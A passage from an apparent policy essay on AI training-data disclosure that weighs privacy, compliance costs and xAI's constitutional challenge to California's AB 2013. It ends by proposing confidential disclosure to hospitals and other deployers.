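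Attackers can already guess that a language model learned from Wikipedia and popular forums, so a list of the largest websites gives them little new information. A list of small, neglected sites would be more dangerous, because attackers might be able to alter those sites. But knowing that a model learned from the records of three city hospitals doesn't let anyone alter those records.

Disclosure threatens privacy mostly when the numbers are small. If a developer names a hospital and says that its data included two patients over the age of 100 with a rare blood disease, a neighbour might recognise them. Long-standing US Medicare rules on data releases generally forbid publishing a count between 1 and 10, and federal privacy rules treat ages over 89 as identifying unless they are grouped as "90 and over". A developer can write "fewer than 11 patients" and protect the patients' privacy without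 weakening the warning, since a hospital should distrust a tool trained on ten such patients as much as one trained on two.

The cost is harder to estimate because nobody has published a reliable figure for what companies spent complying with AB 2013. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that the requirements for high-risk AI in an early draft of the EU's AI Act would cost about €29,000 a year for a typical system. That included about €3,600 for providing information to users and about €4,400 for keeping documentation and records. The €3,600 covers all information for users, and training data is a small part of that.

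If the developer already keeps a datasheet for the authorities, copying a few facts into the manual should cost very little. If it doesn't, someone has to reconstruct what the company did years ago. Smaller developers also pay more per customer. A bill of €3,600 comes to about €7 per customer for a developer with 500 hospitals and €720 for one with five, which fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about fixed costs. Frequent updates add to the cost because AB 2013 requires a new disclosure whenever retraining or fine-tuning materially changes how a system works, and some companies retrain or fine-tune every few weeks.

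### xAI's case against California

Objections based on trade secrets and free speech are more serious, because they could stop a legislature from requiring disclosure at all. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a limited disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the law while the case continued, saying that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

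Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI won only on the preliminary question of whether it had the right to sue. California had argued that xAI had no such right because it faced no real threat, but the judge found the threat sufficient because the state wouldn't rule out action against the company.

#### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that publishing its sources and methods would destroy their value. The argument succeeded in a similar case in 2002, when a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them.

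Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own were. The company wrote about the AI industry in general and conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. It didn't claim that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

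Sokhansanj notes in xAI's favour that AB 2013 reaches back to models released in 2022, when developers had no reason to expect that they would have to describe their data. Courts give more protection to secrets that a company reasonably expected to keep. But Sokhansanj also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published disclosures without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts those as sufficient, xAI has to explain why a similar disclosure would ruin it.

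#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak, and courts judge these laws by tests of different strictness. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and few laws survive. Under the *Central Hudson* test, which covers commercial speech, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet, applies to some disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

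Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives customers information about a product they might use. xAI had argued that the law's real target was political bias in AI. Bernal replied that there is "nothing political" about a consumer wanting to know whether a model learned from certain medical data so they can judge how reliable it is. This reasoning is close to the safety argument for disclosure, although the law's text doesn't mention safety.

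Bernal then applied the *Central Hudson* test and said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also said, in the order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that later evidence might show "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important decisions. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this part of the case, but the company had to show that it was likely to win.

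Research on whether people use documentation could therefore decide whether the law survives. The less detail California demands, the weaker xAI's claim to have lost valuable secrets, but also the weaker the state's claim that the summaries help anyone. Requiring details that hospitals could use would strengthen both claims.

#### Vagueness

xAI's third complaint was that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without trouble, and held that an incomplete list still gives developers fair notice. The judge left open whether the law covers data used in "development" as well as in "training", which could matter because testing data belongs to the first but arguably not the second.

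#### The appeal

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took the case to the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had itself called insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that helping people choose between products is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, sums up the dispute over secrecy as one between the formula for Coca-Cola and the list of ingredients on the bottle.

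MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes one of several briefs filed in support of the law, in which AI researchers and two AI policy organisations argued that undisclosed data can hide illegal material and copies of test questions. This is true, but a high-level summary would leave both almost as hard to detect. Thiel needed the individual links to find the illegal images in LAION-5B, and the topics listed in AB 2013 don't include test questions.

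The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a ruling for either side would leave the constitutional questions open, unless the court effectively resolved them in its reasoning.

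Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling for the company could undo AI transparency laws already in force and block new ones. A narrower ruling is also possible. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the judges treated AB 2013 the same way, the state could more easily defend requiring a plain fact, such as a collection date, than an explanation of how the data serves the system's purpose.

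### Telling deployers in confidence

Most of these objections are to publication. A developer that gave its description only to customers, under a confidentiality agreement, would keep most of its legal protection, because a trade secret remains secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Another California law, SB 53, allows redactions, which Sokhansanj describes as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a successful trade-secret claim. Confidential disclosure to deployers would work similarly, except that they would see the parts that would be redacted from a public version.

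A duty to disclose to buyers would also be easier to defend on free speech grounds. When a hospital buys a sepsis tool, the disclosure is part of a real transaction and describes the product the hospital is paying for. The state could cite patient safety, which is a stronger interest than curiosity, and the burden would be smaller because the developer would disclose to a few hundred customers instead of the public. No court has tested a duty of this kind for AI. The duty would still compel speech, so a developer could object if the law required opinions about bias or open-ended explanations.

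Confidentiality, though, keeps outsiders from examining what developers disclose. Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can study a technical document and explain it to everyone else. Most deployers need that help because they won't notice a subtle flaw themselves. Outside researchers were the ones who showed what the cost label did to Black patients, and a clinic with no data scientists would have depended on them even if its manual had disclosed the label.

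An agreement that stopped one hospital from warning another would be worse than no disclosure. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 already restricts the power of certified record software developers to stop customers from discussing matters such as a product's security and their experience of using it. A disclosure duty could include a similar rule, allowing a hospital that found a dangerous gap in the training data to tell regulators, researchers and other hospitals without asking the developer.

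Much of what a hospital needs to know, such as the dates of the records and the meaning of the labels, is too general to need trade secret protection. The names of data suppliers and the details of filtering are more sensitive, and a developer could put those in a separate annex for customers who sign an agreement. The developer should have to justify each item in the annex, because otherwise developers would soon claim embarrassing gaps in their data as trade secrets.

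This arrangement suits specialised tools with few buyers, such as those for sepsis, hiring or credit. It makes little sense for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because telling every deployer in confidence would amount to publishing. The developer of a general-purpose model could instead give a fuller account of the training data to firms that build medical or hiring software on the model, if the EU's documentation form were changed so that those firms could see the entries on languages and bias checks, which now go only to the authorities.
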